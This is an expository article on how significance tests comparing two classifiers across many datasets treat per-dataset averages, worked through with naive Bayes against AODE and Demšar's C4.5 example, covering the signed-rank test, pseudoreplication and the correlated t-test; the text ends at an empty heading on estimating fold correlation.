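# What significance tests on average accuracy differences across datasets leave out

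## Comparing two classifiers on many datasets

In machine learning, a classifier assigns an example to one of several categories, such as an email to "junk" or "wanted". A learning algorithm constructs a classifier from examples whose categories are known. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm usually want to show that it produces more accurate classifiers than an existing one. They run both on a collection of datasets, measure the difference in accuracy many times on each, average the measurements for each dataset, and run a significance test on the averages. The averaging leaves out how uncertain each average is and how strongly the measurements behind it are correlated. Some researchers consider this omission harmless, while others see it as a reason to replace the procedure.

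The difference between a classifier and a learning algorithm matters in practice. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives the example of a company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells. It needs one good classifier to build into every unit. A company that sells a mail program whose junk filter keeps learning from its user needs a good learning algorithm, because the program will train new classifiers for every customer. Comparisons over many datasets concern learning algorithms, although people in the field habitually write "classifier" for both.

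### Cross-validation and paired differences

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. An algorithm can memorise the examples it was trained on, so measuring accuracy on those examples would overstate it. Researchers therefore train the algorithm on one part of the data, the training set, and measure accuracy on another, the test set.

Many datasets are too small to permanently set aside a large test set, so researchers usually use k-fold cross-validation instead. With 200 examples and k = 10, the researcher shuffles the examples and divides them into ten folds of 20. She trains the algorithm on nine folds, measures the resulting classifier's accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. One run gives ten accuracies. Because the result depends partly on the shuffle, she can reshuffle and repeat the procedure. Ten runs give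 100 accuracies, which are not independent because the training sets overlap.

In each round, the researcher trains both algorithms on the same training set, tests the resulting classifiers on the same test set, and subtracts one accuracy from the other. Some folds contain harder examples, which lower both accuracies, so much of that variation cancels in the subtraction. (The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and here the covariance is usually large.) Williams (2026) points out in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* that medical researchers often lack this advantage because they can usefully give a patient either drug A or drug B, but not both.

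Some notation helps from here on. Suppose there are q datasets, and researchers carry out m runs of k-fold cross-validation on each. Every dataset then yields n = m × k differences. For dataset i, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, write them as x_i1, x_i2, …, x_in. Their mean is the dataset average:

x̄_i = (x_i1 + x_i2 + … + x_in) / n

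The dataset average estimates the true difference, δ_i. Corani and colleagues define δ_i as the mean result of an experiment repeated many times. Each repetition draws a fresh dataset of the same size from the same source, trains both algorithms on it, and measures the difference in accuracy on a large test set. Nobody can do this with an ordinary dataset of limited size, but it is possible with synthetic data, and they did it for a pair of standard algorithms, using 500 fresh training sets and 5,000 test examples each time.

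x̄_i and δ_i are slightly mismatched because ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90% of the examples, while δ_i refers to training sets the size of the whole dataset. Every resampling method has this problem. Dietterich deals with it by assuming that the relative performance of two algorithms changes slowly with training set size. He notes that performance changes smoothly in most applications, though theoretical work on learning curves has found exceptions.

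The true difference also varies between datasets. If the q datasets are a sample from a larger population, the true differences in that population have mean δ_0 and standard deviation σ_0, the between-dataset spread.

### Naive Bayes against aode on 54 datasets

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the statistics of such comparisons, works through one at length, between naive Bayes and the averaged one-dependence estimator (AODE). Naive Bayes estimates the probability of each category from an example's attributes. It assumes that the attributes are independent of one another within a category, which is seldom true of real data. Webb, Boughton and Wang (2005) proposed AODE in *Not So Naive Bayes* to weaken this assumption. AODE builds a small family of models and averages over them. In each model, the attributes may depend on one chosen attribute as well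 as on the category.

Benavoli and colleagues ran both algorithms in WEKA, a free collection of machine learning software, on 54 datasets from the WEKA website, with ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on each. So q is 54 and n is 100. Each algorithm produced 5,400 classifiers, which gives 5,400 paired differences. The table shows some of the published accuracies for three of the datasets, in per cent. The third line for each dataset is naive Bayes minus aode, so a negative number means aode was more accurate.

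| Dataset | | First four folds | | | | … | Last two folds | | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anneal | naive Bayes | 94.44 | 98.89 | 94.44 | 98.89 | … | 94.38 | 97.75 | |
| | aode | 96.67 | 100.0 | 96.67 | 100.0 | … | 96.63 | 97.75 | |
| | difference | −2.23 | −1.11 | −2.23 | −1.11 | … | −2.25 | 0.00 | −1.94 |
| cmc | naive Bayes | 51.35 | 50.68 | 54.73 | 59.18 | … | 50.34 | 48.30 | |
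| | aode | 52.70 | 50.68 | 52.70 | 55.10 | … | 52.38 | 48.98 | |
| | difference | −1.35 | 0.00 | +2.03 | +4.08 | … | −2.04 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| zoo | naive Bayes | 81.82 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.00 | … | 90.00 | 100.0 | |
| | aode | 90.91 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.00 | … | 90.00 | 100.0 | |
| | difference | −9.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | … | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.68 |

The rows for cmc show the effect of pairing. Naive Bayes's accuracy ranges from 48.3% to 59.2% across these six folds, but aode's accuracy rises and falls with it, so the differences stay between −2.0 and +4.1 points. The zoo dataset is tiny. Its first fold evidently contains eleven examples, of which naive Bayes classified nine correctly and aode ten, so one example accounts for the nine-point difference. The two classifiers tie in the other five folds shown.

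The usual analysis averages each set of 100 differences, reducing 5,400 numbers to 54. Benavoli and colleagues list nearly equal averages for the cmc and zoo datasets, −0.72 and −0.68, although the differences on the individual folds look nothing alike.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, Type I error and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For a single dataset this means δ_i = 0, and across datasets it means that the true differences in the population centre on zero. Benavoli and colleagues object that a hypothesis of exactly zero difference is practically always false, and that everyone knows this before the experiment begins. With enough data, a researcher can reject it even if the difference is trivial.

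To test the null hypothesis, the researcher computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from what that hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize these other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not identify which one failed. When the data come from cross-validation, the failed assumption may be that the measurements are independent.

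A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. For the dataset audiology, a t-test adapted to cross-validation gives p = 0.622 for naive Bayes against aode. This does not mean there is a 62% chance that the two perform equally well, and for the same reason 1 − p is not the probability that one of them is better. The p-value does not measure the size of a difference either. On the dataset hepatitis it is 0.048, just under the customary threshold of 0.05, for an average difference of about a fifth of a percentage point. People find these mistakes hard to avoid. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, who ranged from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology,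 and found widespread misunderstanding in every group.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error. The researcher chooses a significance level α in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger than α. If the test's assumptions hold and α is 0.05, she will make a Type I error in at most 5% of the cases in which the null hypothesis is true. This is a long-run error rate, not the probability that a particular rejection is mistaken. If the assumptions fail, the error rate can exceed α. Dietterich examined five tests for comparing two algorithms on one dataset and found that two tests in wide use at the time could produce Type I errors so often that he advised researchers never to use them.

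Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. It increases with the size of the true difference and the number of independent measurements, and decreases as the measurements get noisier. High power is not enough if the test also rejects true null hypotheses too often. The most powerful test in Dietterich's experiments, a t-test on ten-fold cross-validation results, had a somewhat elevated rate of Type I errors. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses that the sample size in a comparison over many datasets is the number of datasets, which is usually well below 30 and can be as small as five. For naive Bayes against aode it is 54. Repeating cross-validation can make each dataset's average less noisy, but it does not increase the sample size.

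### Better on which data?

The question of which classifier is better can refer to one dataset, a given collection of datasets, or datasets that nobody has tried yet. The same 5,400 differences are relevant to all three versions of the question, but the answers may be different.

Someone with a single problem to solve wants to know whether δ_i is above or below zero for that dataset. For anneal, the direct evidence is the 100 differences measured on it. Most of Dietterich's paper is about this situation, with two algorithms, one small dataset, and no data to spare for a separate test set.

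A researcher summing up an experiment may instead ask which algorithm is better on average over its datasets, that is, whether (δ_1 + … + δ_q) / q is positive or negative. The datasets are fixed, so the only uncertainty is how closely the average measured on each dataset matches the true difference. If she could measure all 54 true differences perfectly, she could answer the question exactly but would still not know what to expect on a 55th dataset. Corani and colleagues see the same weakness in an earlier Bayesian method, which estimates the probability that one classifier is more accurate than the other on more than half of the q datasets, and whose conclusions apply only to those datasets.

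Most papers that introduce an algorithm imply the broader claim that it will do better on new datasets. Dietterich called this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning", and he complained that researchers were answering it with tests that ignored the uncertainty of the individual comparisons. For this claim, the datasets count as a sample. Williams describes the problem in terms of experimental design, where the two algorithms are a fixed factor because the researcher cares about those two specifically, and the datasets are a random factor because she wants to generalise beyond the ones she used. Uncertainty would remain even with perfect measurement, because another 54 datasets would have had other true differences.

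Knowing δ_0, the average accuracy difference across the population of datasets, does not determine which algorithm will be better on the next dataset. Suppose the first algorithm is better by one percentage point on average, and the true differences are normally distributed across datasets with a standard deviation of three points. The second algorithm would then be better on about 37% of new datasets, and further testing would not change that. Corani and colleagues therefore focus their main inference on the next, unseen dataset rather than on δ_0.

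It is also unclear what population the 54 datasets represent. Benavoli and colleagues took a ready-made collection from a website rather than drawing datasets at random from a defined population. "A new dataset" therefore has to mean something like one more dataset of the kind that ends up in such collections, and readers whose own data look very different should be careful about applying the result to them.

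## The two-step test and the reasons for it

The usual procedure first averages the results within each dataset, giving q averages, x̄_1 to x̄_q, and then applies a significance test to those averages. Demšar recommended the signed-rank test for the second step in 2006, and papers still cite him for it.

Frank Wilcoxon published the signed-rank test in 1945. The idea behind it is that if neither algorithm is better, a difference of a given size should favour one of them about as often as the other, so the large differences should not pile up on one side. The researcher checks this as follows:

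1. She sorts the dataset averages by size, ignoring their signs, and gives the smallest rank 1 and the largest rank q. Averages of equal size share the mean of the ranks they occupy.
2. She adds up the ranks of the datasets on which one algorithm did better (R+) and, separately, the ranks of those on which the other did better (R−). If some differences are exactly zero, she splits their ranks evenly between the two sums, leaving out one such dataset if their number is odd.
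3. She compares the smaller sum, T, with a critical value from a table. If T is no larger than the critical value, she rejects the null hypothesis.

Together the two sums come to q(q + 1)/2. Under the null hypothesis each should be around half of that, while a T near zero means that one algorithm has nearly all the ranks. The printed tables usually stop at about 25 datasets. Beyond that T is roughly normally distributed, and the researcher can calculate

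z = (T − q(q + 1)/4) / √(q(q + 1)(2q + 1)/24)

and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if z is below −1.96.

### Tuned and untuned C4.5 on 14 datasets

Demšar's example uses C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. A decision tree classifies an item by testing its attributes in sequence until it reaches a leaf, which determines the category. The parameter m sets the minimum number of training examples in a leaf. A higher m gives a smaller tree, which is less able to memorise its training examples.

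Demšar compared C4.5 with m fixed at zero against a version that chose m from nine values between 0 and 50 by an inner cross-validation on the training examples. He measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Each AUC in the table is an average over five folds, and the rows are ordered from the smallest difference to the largest.

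| Rank | Dataset | m = 0 | Tuned m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
| 1.5 | mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3.5 | adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 |
| 3.5 | iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 |
| 5 | ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 |
| 6 | liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 |
| 7 | breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 |
| 8 | voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 |
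| 9 | breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 |
| 10 | wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 |
| 11 | primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 |
| 12 | cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 |
| 13 | rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 |
| 14 | lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 |

Lung cancer and mushroom show no difference, so they share ranks 1 and 2 and get 1.5 each. The adult sample and iris differ by 0.005 in opposite directions and share ranks 3 and 4. Tuning did better on ten datasets and worse on two. Each rank sum also receives half of the three points that belong to the two ties:

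R+ = 1.5 + 3.5 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 93

R− = 1.5 + 3.5 + 7 = 12

T is therefore 12. For 14 datasets and a significance level of 0.05, the critical value is 21, so Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well.

The critical value comes from counting the ways the ranks can be divided between the two sums. Under the null hypothesis, each rank is equally likely to go to either sum, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 equally likely outcomes. Ignoring ties, 140 of them give a T of 12 or less, so the p-value is about 0.009.

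The second step uses only the q averages. It does not use the number of measurements n, the within-dataset spread s_i or the fold correlation ρ, so it also leaves out the sampling variance v_i, which depends on all three. In the example, the adult sample and iris have the same weight, and they would even if the five folds had given similar results on one and very different results on the other. Measuring each dataset once would give the same p-value as measuring it 100 times if the averages were the same.

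The signed-rank test uses only the signs of the average differences and their order by size. Demšar still advises against rounding the differences to one or two decimals first, because rounding creates ties and reduces the test's power.

### Other tests on the same averages

Researchers can use other tests in the second step on the same q averages. The paired t-test divides the mean of the averages by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √q. This standard deviation measures the spread of the averages across datasets, not the within-dataset spread s_i. For the C4.5 example, the mean is 0.0155 and the standard error is 0.0054, which gives t = 2.85. This is above the critical value of 2.16, so the t-test also rejects the null hypothesis.

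The sign test counts wins and ignores the size of the differences. Tuned C4.5 has ten wins and two ties, and Demšar splits the ties evenly to get 11 wins out of 14. His table of critical values, which matches a normal approximation, requires 11 wins, so he calls the difference significant. An exact binomial calculation gives p = 0.057, just short of significance. The sign test assumes very little. Unlike the signed-rank test, it doesn't require the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. But Demšar considers it too weak to be generally useful.

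The Friedman test can compare more than two algorithms. The researcher ranks the algorithms within each dataset by their average scores, then tests whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With only two algorithms, this amounts to the sign test. Demšar added two more versions of C4.5 to his example, one that tuned a second parameter alone and one that tuned it together with m. The mean ranks of the four versions ranged from 1.96 to 3.14, and the Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all four were equivalent (its statistic was 3.69, against a critical value of 2.85).

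A Friedman test does not identify which algorithms differ. Demšar described a follow-up, the Nemenyi test, under which two algorithms differ significantly if their mean ranks are far enough apart. In the C4.5 example, the required distance was 1.25 and the largest gap was 1.18, so no pair differed significantly. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, objected that the result for two algorithms depends on which others are in the experiment. They compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, adding each of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers from their collection in turn. The difference in mean ranks was significant in only seven of the ten cases, although the accuracies of the two classifiers never changed. The signed-rank test uses only those two classifiers' results, and its p-value was 0.0002 in every case.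 They recommended following the Friedman test with signed-rank or sign tests on each pair, and adjusting the significance level for the number of pairs.

### Why Demšar left out the variance

Demšar writes that he "will not record the variance of these scores" and will only assume that the measured results are reliable. To make this assumption reasonable, he asks for enough experiments on each dataset and, preferably, the same random samples for all algorithms.

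He was writing for a field that had no established procedure. He went through the International Conference on Machine Learning papers from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 relevant to his study. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of them used some procedure to compare the classifiers overall. To test significance, they relied almost entirely on t-tests between pairs of algorithms, and few corrected for the number of tests.

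His central argument is that the dataset is the unit of sampling. With a single dataset, a researcher has to work out from the folds how uncertain their mean is. Because the folds are correlated, the ordinary formula gives a standard error that is too small, and she commits too many Type I errors. With many datasets she does not need that formula. We can write each average as

x̄_i = δ_i + e_i

where e_i is the measurement error. Correlation between the folds makes e_i larger than it would be with n independent measurements. But larger errors also make the averages scatter more widely from dataset to dataset, and the t-test takes its standard error from that scatter. The signed-rank test does not estimate a standard error from the folds either. It needs independence between the datasets, not between the folds. Demšar concludes that the elevated Type I error of single-dataset tests is not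 an issue here, and that comparing algorithms over many datasets is actually the simpler problem. (Whether averages with very different errors should all count equally is a separate question.)

The overlap between training sets does not bias the average either. The mean of 100 correlated measurements has the same expected value as the mean of 100 independent ones, although it is less precise. Demšar therefore lets researchers use any form of cross-validation to obtain the averages.

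Demšar considered keeping the results of individual folds. Some versions of the Friedman test and of the analysis of variance accept several measurements for each algorithm and dataset, but they require those measurements to be independent, and fold results are not independent because their training sets overlap. In 2006 he wrote that he knew of no test that could account for the overlap, though he later co-authored a method that does.

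Some researchers had tried to allow for noise by testing each dataset separately and counting only the significant wins. Demšar objects with a thought experiment in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but hardly all 1,000. Counting only the significant wins would give a total of zero and discard this evidence. I find this a convincing argument against that particular filter, because small, uncertain differences can add up to strong evidence if they consistently favor the same algorithm.

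One of Demšar's remaining reasons for using ranks is that accuracies may not be comparable across datasets. A gain of one percentage point may be trivial on a dataset where every algorithm gets 60% and impressive on one where they all get 98%. The t-test adds these gains together as if they were the same quantity. The signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight, but not in proportion to their size, so it depends less on the differences being exactly comparable.

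The other reason is that ranks limit the influence of outliers. Suppose that untuned C4.5 had done much worse on lymphography, so that the difference there was 0.300 instead of 0.063. This would be further evidence for tuning. The rank of lymphography would still be 14, and the signed-rank test would give the same result. But t would fall from 2.85 to 1.55, because the outlier raises the standard error proportionally more than the mean, and the t-test would no longer reject the null hypothesis.

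If the differences are normally distributed, the t-test has more power than the signed-rank test. Demšar doubted that they usually are, and a researcher with a dozen datasets can hardly check. He therefore compared the two tests using common learning algorithms and 1,000 random draws of ten datasets from a pool of forty real ones. The draws could favour datasets that suited one of the algorithms, to imitate a researcher who picks datasets on which a new method should do well. The signed-rank test gave lower p-values than the t-test and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost all cases. Demšar took this as a sign that real differences violate the t-test's assumptions. The experiment measured only how often each test rejected the null hypothesis, and he acknowledged that it could not show which rejections were correct.

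### Pooling the folds instead

Testing all the measurements at once, without first averaging them within each dataset, can inflate t without adding information. For naive Bayes against aode, the test would use 5,400 differences instead of 54. If all 100 differences on each dataset were identical, pooling them would just copy each dataset's average 100 times. The mean would stay the same, but the calculated standard error would shrink by a factor of about ten and t would grow by the same factor.

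Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent". The paper advises finding the level at which the experimental conditions vary independently and treating it as the unit of analysis. For a claim about new datasets, the unit of analysis is the dataset.

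*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately demonstrates how repeated measurements can make a difference look significant. The paper compares two penalty settings for a scoring rule, with mean scores of 0.8136 and 0.8167 on a measure of classification quality. A signed-rank test that treated all 90 pairs of results as independent gave p = 0.017, or 0.034 after correction for multiple tests. But the 90 pairs included repeated runs under the same conditions, and even two readings of the same run, so 90 overstated the effective sample size about tenfold. When the test counted each set of conditions once, the same differences were not significant.

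Averaging is clearly better than pooling. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), which compares prediction models on 101 datasets, averages the scores from five folds on each dataset before applying the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. It calls this averaging "essential to avoid pseudoreplication".

### The procedure in 2026

Guidelines and recent papers still recommend this approach. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) advises using rank tests when results are not comparable across datasets. *Position* (Oh, 2026) calls the signed-rank test a standard recommendation for comparing two models, but objects that many claims of superiority still rest on a mean score alone. Oh examined ten public benchmarks and found that a few outlying datasets often produced the lead.

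*Beyond IID* (2026), one of the larger recent applications of the two-step test, compares 27 methods for making predictions from tables of data. The methods are 11 models, most in several versions. The researchers selected 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates and excluded duplicates, which helps keep the datasets independent. For each dataset, they rescaled the errors so that the best method scored 0 and the worst 1, and averaged the results over the folds. A Friedman test on the averages rejected the hypothesis that all methods were equivalent. The researchers then ran signed-rank tests on all 351 pairs of methods, using Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are many comparisons, and found significant differences in 260 pairs.

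The researchers in this study used more train-test splits for smaller datasets, which give noisier measurements, to keep noise from distorting the results. The number of splits ranged from one for the very largest datasets to 60 for the smallest. After the averaging, each dataset contributes one number to the signed-rank test, regardless of how many splits it had.

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) defend the averaging in *Do You Even Need More Data?*. They asked whether language models can classify rows of a table without seeing any labelled examples. For each of five models and 24 datasets, they averaged the AUC over up to five runs and subtracted 0.5, the score expected from guessing. They applied a one-sided signed-rank test to each model's differences. The dataset is their unit of analysis, and they write that "averaging runs only reduces sensitivity to demonstration sampling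 within each dataset". They also count it as a practical advantage that the test needs only one summary score per dataset and no stored predictions for individual examples. Anyone can therefore apply it to a published table of results.

Rank tests lose power when there are few datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes Demšar's protocol as its "backbone", but has only 14 datasets for one of its two tasks and seven for the other. It therefore adds a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which gives the probability that one method is better and the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

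*Beyond IID* also provides some evidence that noisy averages need not make an overall comparison unreliable. Recalculating the paper's leaderboard with a single split per dataset changed the methods' overall win rates by well under one percentage point on average. The rankings on individual datasets were much less stable, and on several datasets the win rates moved by more than 20 points, which the paper describes as close to random noise. These errors largely cancel out over 142 datasets. This is less reassuring for a study with 14 datasets, where a few noisy averages can make up a large part of the rank sums.

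## How uncertain each dataset's average is

The sampling variance v_i of a dataset average is the square of its standard error. It depends on the number of measurements n, the within-dataset spread s_i, and the fold correlation ρ. The researcher chooses n and can calculate s_i from her results, but she cannot observe ρ, which is the main reason v_i is hard to estimate.

### Why the spread differs between datasets

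Test set size has the most obvious effect on this uncertainty. Suppose two fixed classifiers are equally accurate overall, and on a share d of the examples exactly one of them is right. On a test set of n_te examples, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of √(d/n_te). If d is 10%, the standard deviation is ten percentage points for a test set of ten examples and one point for a test set of 1,000.

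The difficulty of the dataset limits d. If both classifiers get 1% of the examples wrong, exactly one of them can be right on at most 2%, and with 100 test examples the standard deviation is at most 1.4 points. If both get 40% wrong, d can be as high as 80% and the standard deviation almost nine points.

Class imbalance can make a dataset's average difference more or less certain, depending on the metric. When 95% of the examples belong to one category, two algorithms that nearly always predict that category will seldom disagree, so the differences in accuracy vary little. The AUC can vary more, because each test set may contain very few positive examples. If five of 100 examples are positive, five-fold cross-validation leaves about one in each test set, and the AUC for that fold depends on how the classifier scores that example relative to the negative ones.

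The classifiers have been treated as fixed so far, but cross-validation trains new ones for every fold. Dietterich lists the choice of training data as a separate source of variation. Some algorithms are unstable, meaning that adding or removing a few training examples can greatly change the classifier. Decision trees are the standard example. Other algorithms, such as neural networks that start from random weights, can produce different classifiers each time they are trained on the same data. Dietterich's remaining source is mislabelled examples, which limit how low any algorithm's error rate can go.

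Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured the effect of the training data alone. They compared six methods that predict a number along with its uncertainty. For each training set size, they drew 50 random training sets from a pool of 840 synthetic examples and tested every resulting model on the same test set. With 50 training examples, the standard deviation of the error score was 0.015 for the steadiest method and 0.023 for an ordinary neural network. With 500 examples, these fell to 0.004 and 0.008. For another method, whose training sometimes failed to converge, it fell from 2.553 to 0.010, even with the failed runs excluded. The spread therefore depends on the algorithms as well as the data, and the difference between two algorithms may be steady on one dataset but not on another.

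The figures for 500 examples are probably too low. Two random training sets of 500 from a pool of 840 share about 60% of their examples, so they differ less than two fresh training sets would. For a simple statistic such as the average of the examples, this overlap would make the standard deviation about 36% too small. The same problem is worse in cross-validation.

*Automated Machine Learning in Radiomics* (Lozano-Montoya, Soria-Olivas and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that build classifiers automatically from measurements of medical images. It used ten datasets with between 74 and 577 patients each, and calculated how much each program's AUC varied over five folds. AUC varied so much on the two smallest datasets, with 74 and 102 patients, that the researchers considered comparisons on them unreliable. Size did not explain all of the variation, since a dataset of 114 patients gave fairly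 stable results, while one with 333 patients varied more than several smaller ones. These spreads are for single programs, and paired differences would vary less. For the overall comparison, the researchers used the two-step test, with signed-rank tests on the average AUCs.

### Why the folds are correlated

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, or 89% of their examples. If the dataset contains a few unusual examples that mislead one of the algorithms, each of those examples will be in nine of the ten training sets and will affect nearly all the measurements in a similar way.

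Dietterich illustrates this with the nearest neighbour algorithm, which gives each new example the category of the most similar training example. A dataset might have a large cluster of examples from one category and a small cluster from another. If it is divided into two folds and the whole small cluster is in one of them, both accuracies fall. When that fold is the test set, the training set has no examples of the small cluster's category, so the algorithm misclassifies the whole cluster. When that fold is the training set, some examples from the small cluster may be the nearest neighbours of test examples from the large one, which causes errors. If the small cluster is divided evenly between the folds, both accuracies rise, so the two are positively correlated.

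The correlation also affects differences between algorithms. Dietterich ran many ten-fold cross-validations of two equally accurate algorithms on a letter recognition task and compared the differences from pairs of folds. The differences were significantly correlated for folds within the same cross-validation, but not for folds from cross-validations on independent datasets.

Repeating cross-validation adds another kind of overlap. Each example is tested once within a run, but the next run tests every example again, with mostly the same examples in the training set. If one classifier tends to get a particular example wrong, it will probably do so in all ten runs.

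### The sampling variance of an average

The usual formula for v_i treats all pairs of measurements on a dataset as equally correlated. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, write this model out in full: the n differences have the same mean δ_i and the same variance σ_i², and any two of them have covariance ρσ_i². An equivalent description divides each measurement into three parts:

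x_ij = δ_i + c_i + u_ij

Here c_i is an error shared by all measurements on the dataset, which arises because the dataset is only one sample from its source. The error u_ij affects only one measurement and is independent of the other errors. The variance of c_i is ρσ_i², and the variance of each u_ij is (1 − ρ)σ_i².

Averaging n measurements divides the variance of the separate errors by n. It does nothing to the common error, because every measurement contains the same one. The sampling variance is therefore

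v_i = ρσ_i² + (1 − ρ)σ_i² / n

The researcher does not know σ_i², and the observed variance s_i² underestimates it. The common error moves all n measurements up or down together, so it has no effect on how far they lie from their own average. What s_i² estimates is the variance of the separate errors, (1 − ρ)σ_i². Replacing σ_i² with s_i²/(1 − ρ) gives

v_i = s_i² (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ))

If ρ is zero, this reduces to the ordinary s_i²/n. Otherwise the second term remains however large n becomes.

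In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio (2003) used this variance to adapt the t-test to resampled data. They called their version the corrected t-test, though later papers often call it the correlated t-test. The researcher divides x̄_i by √v_i and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ, she uses the share of the data in each test set, which is 1/k in k-fold cross-validation. With ten folds, ρ is 0.1 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9.

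### What 100 measurements are worth

On the dataset anneal, the 100 differences between naive Bayes and aode have a mean of −0.0194 and a standard deviation of 0.01583. Benavoli and colleagues apply the correlated t-test to them:

√v_i = 0.01583 × √(1/100 + 1/9) = 0.0055

t = −0.0194 / 0.0055 = −3.52

The p-value is 0.00065. If the 100 measurements were independent, the standard error would be 0.01583/√100, or 0.0016, and t would be about −12. Both calculations favour aode, but accounting for the correlation widens the 95% confidence interval for its advantage from 1.6–2.3 percentage points to about 0.9–3.0.

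For ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, the correction makes every standard error about 3.5 times as large. Benavoli and colleagues list p-values from the correlated t-test for all 54 datasets, and 19 of them are below 0.05. If a researcher ignored the correlation, each standard error would be divided by 3.5, and 36 of the p-values would be below 0.05.

The standard error of n results is the same as that of 1/(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)) independent measurements with the same spread. For 100 results, this is only 8.3 measurements. The table shows how the equivalent number of independent measurements changes with the number of runs. The standard errors are for anneal, in percentage points, and assume that its spread would stay the same.

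| Runs of ten-fold cross-validation | Measurements | Equivalent independent measurements | Standard error with ρ = 0.1 | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 500 | 8.8 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| no limit | no limit | 9.0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Going from one run to ten reduces the standard error by about a quarter, while going from ten to 50 takes five times as much computing and reduces it by only 3%. Corani and Benavoli recommend ten runs, in line with earlier advice. The formula that assumes independence gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.5 after one run, 3.5 after ten and 7.5 after 50.

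The limit of nine arises because repetition removes only the error that comes from how the dataset is shuffled. With endless repetition, the average would settle on its value over all possible ways of dividing this dataset. That value would still differ from δ_i, because another dataset from the same source would have given a different one, and only new examples can reduce that error.

This also limits the complaint by Benavoli and colleagues that enough data will reject any null hypothesis. In their example, the hepatitis dataset, the p-value is 0.077 with 15 of the measurements and 0.048 with all 100. It crosses the 0.05 threshold, but the change is small for nearly seven times as many measurements. By the formula, the additional 85 reduce the standard error by about 17% if the spread stays the same, and further runs could reduce it by only another 4%. With ten folds, t cannot exceed three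 times the ratio of the average to the within-dataset spread, so more runs will not produce a significant result if the average is less than about two-thirds of the spread.

### Ecoli and iris

A p-value alone does not show how precisely a researcher has measured a difference. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this with density plots, which are smoothed histograms, for the datasets ecoli and iris. The correlated t-test gives a p-value of around 0.001 for both datasets. But the differences for ecoli range from 10 points in favour of naive Bayes to 25 points in favour of aode, while those for iris range only from zero to 7 points in favour of aode.

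The p-values are similar because the test depends on the ratio of the average to its standard error. With 100 measurements and ρ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.001 means that the average is about 1.2 times the within-dataset spread. Ecoli has a large average difference and a large spread, and both are several times smaller for iris. The estimated range for the accuracy gained from aode is therefore fairly narrow for iris and wide for ecoli.

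Benavoli and colleagues describe the 35-point range for ecoli as the uncertainty of the result and note that it includes zero. This can mislead, because the range describes individual folds. The standard error of the average is about a third of the within-dataset spread, and a 95% confidence interval for ecoli's true difference would exclude zero, as its p-value of 0.001 implies. The average is still far more uncertain for ecoli than for iris.

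### Why one cross-validation cannot reveal ρ

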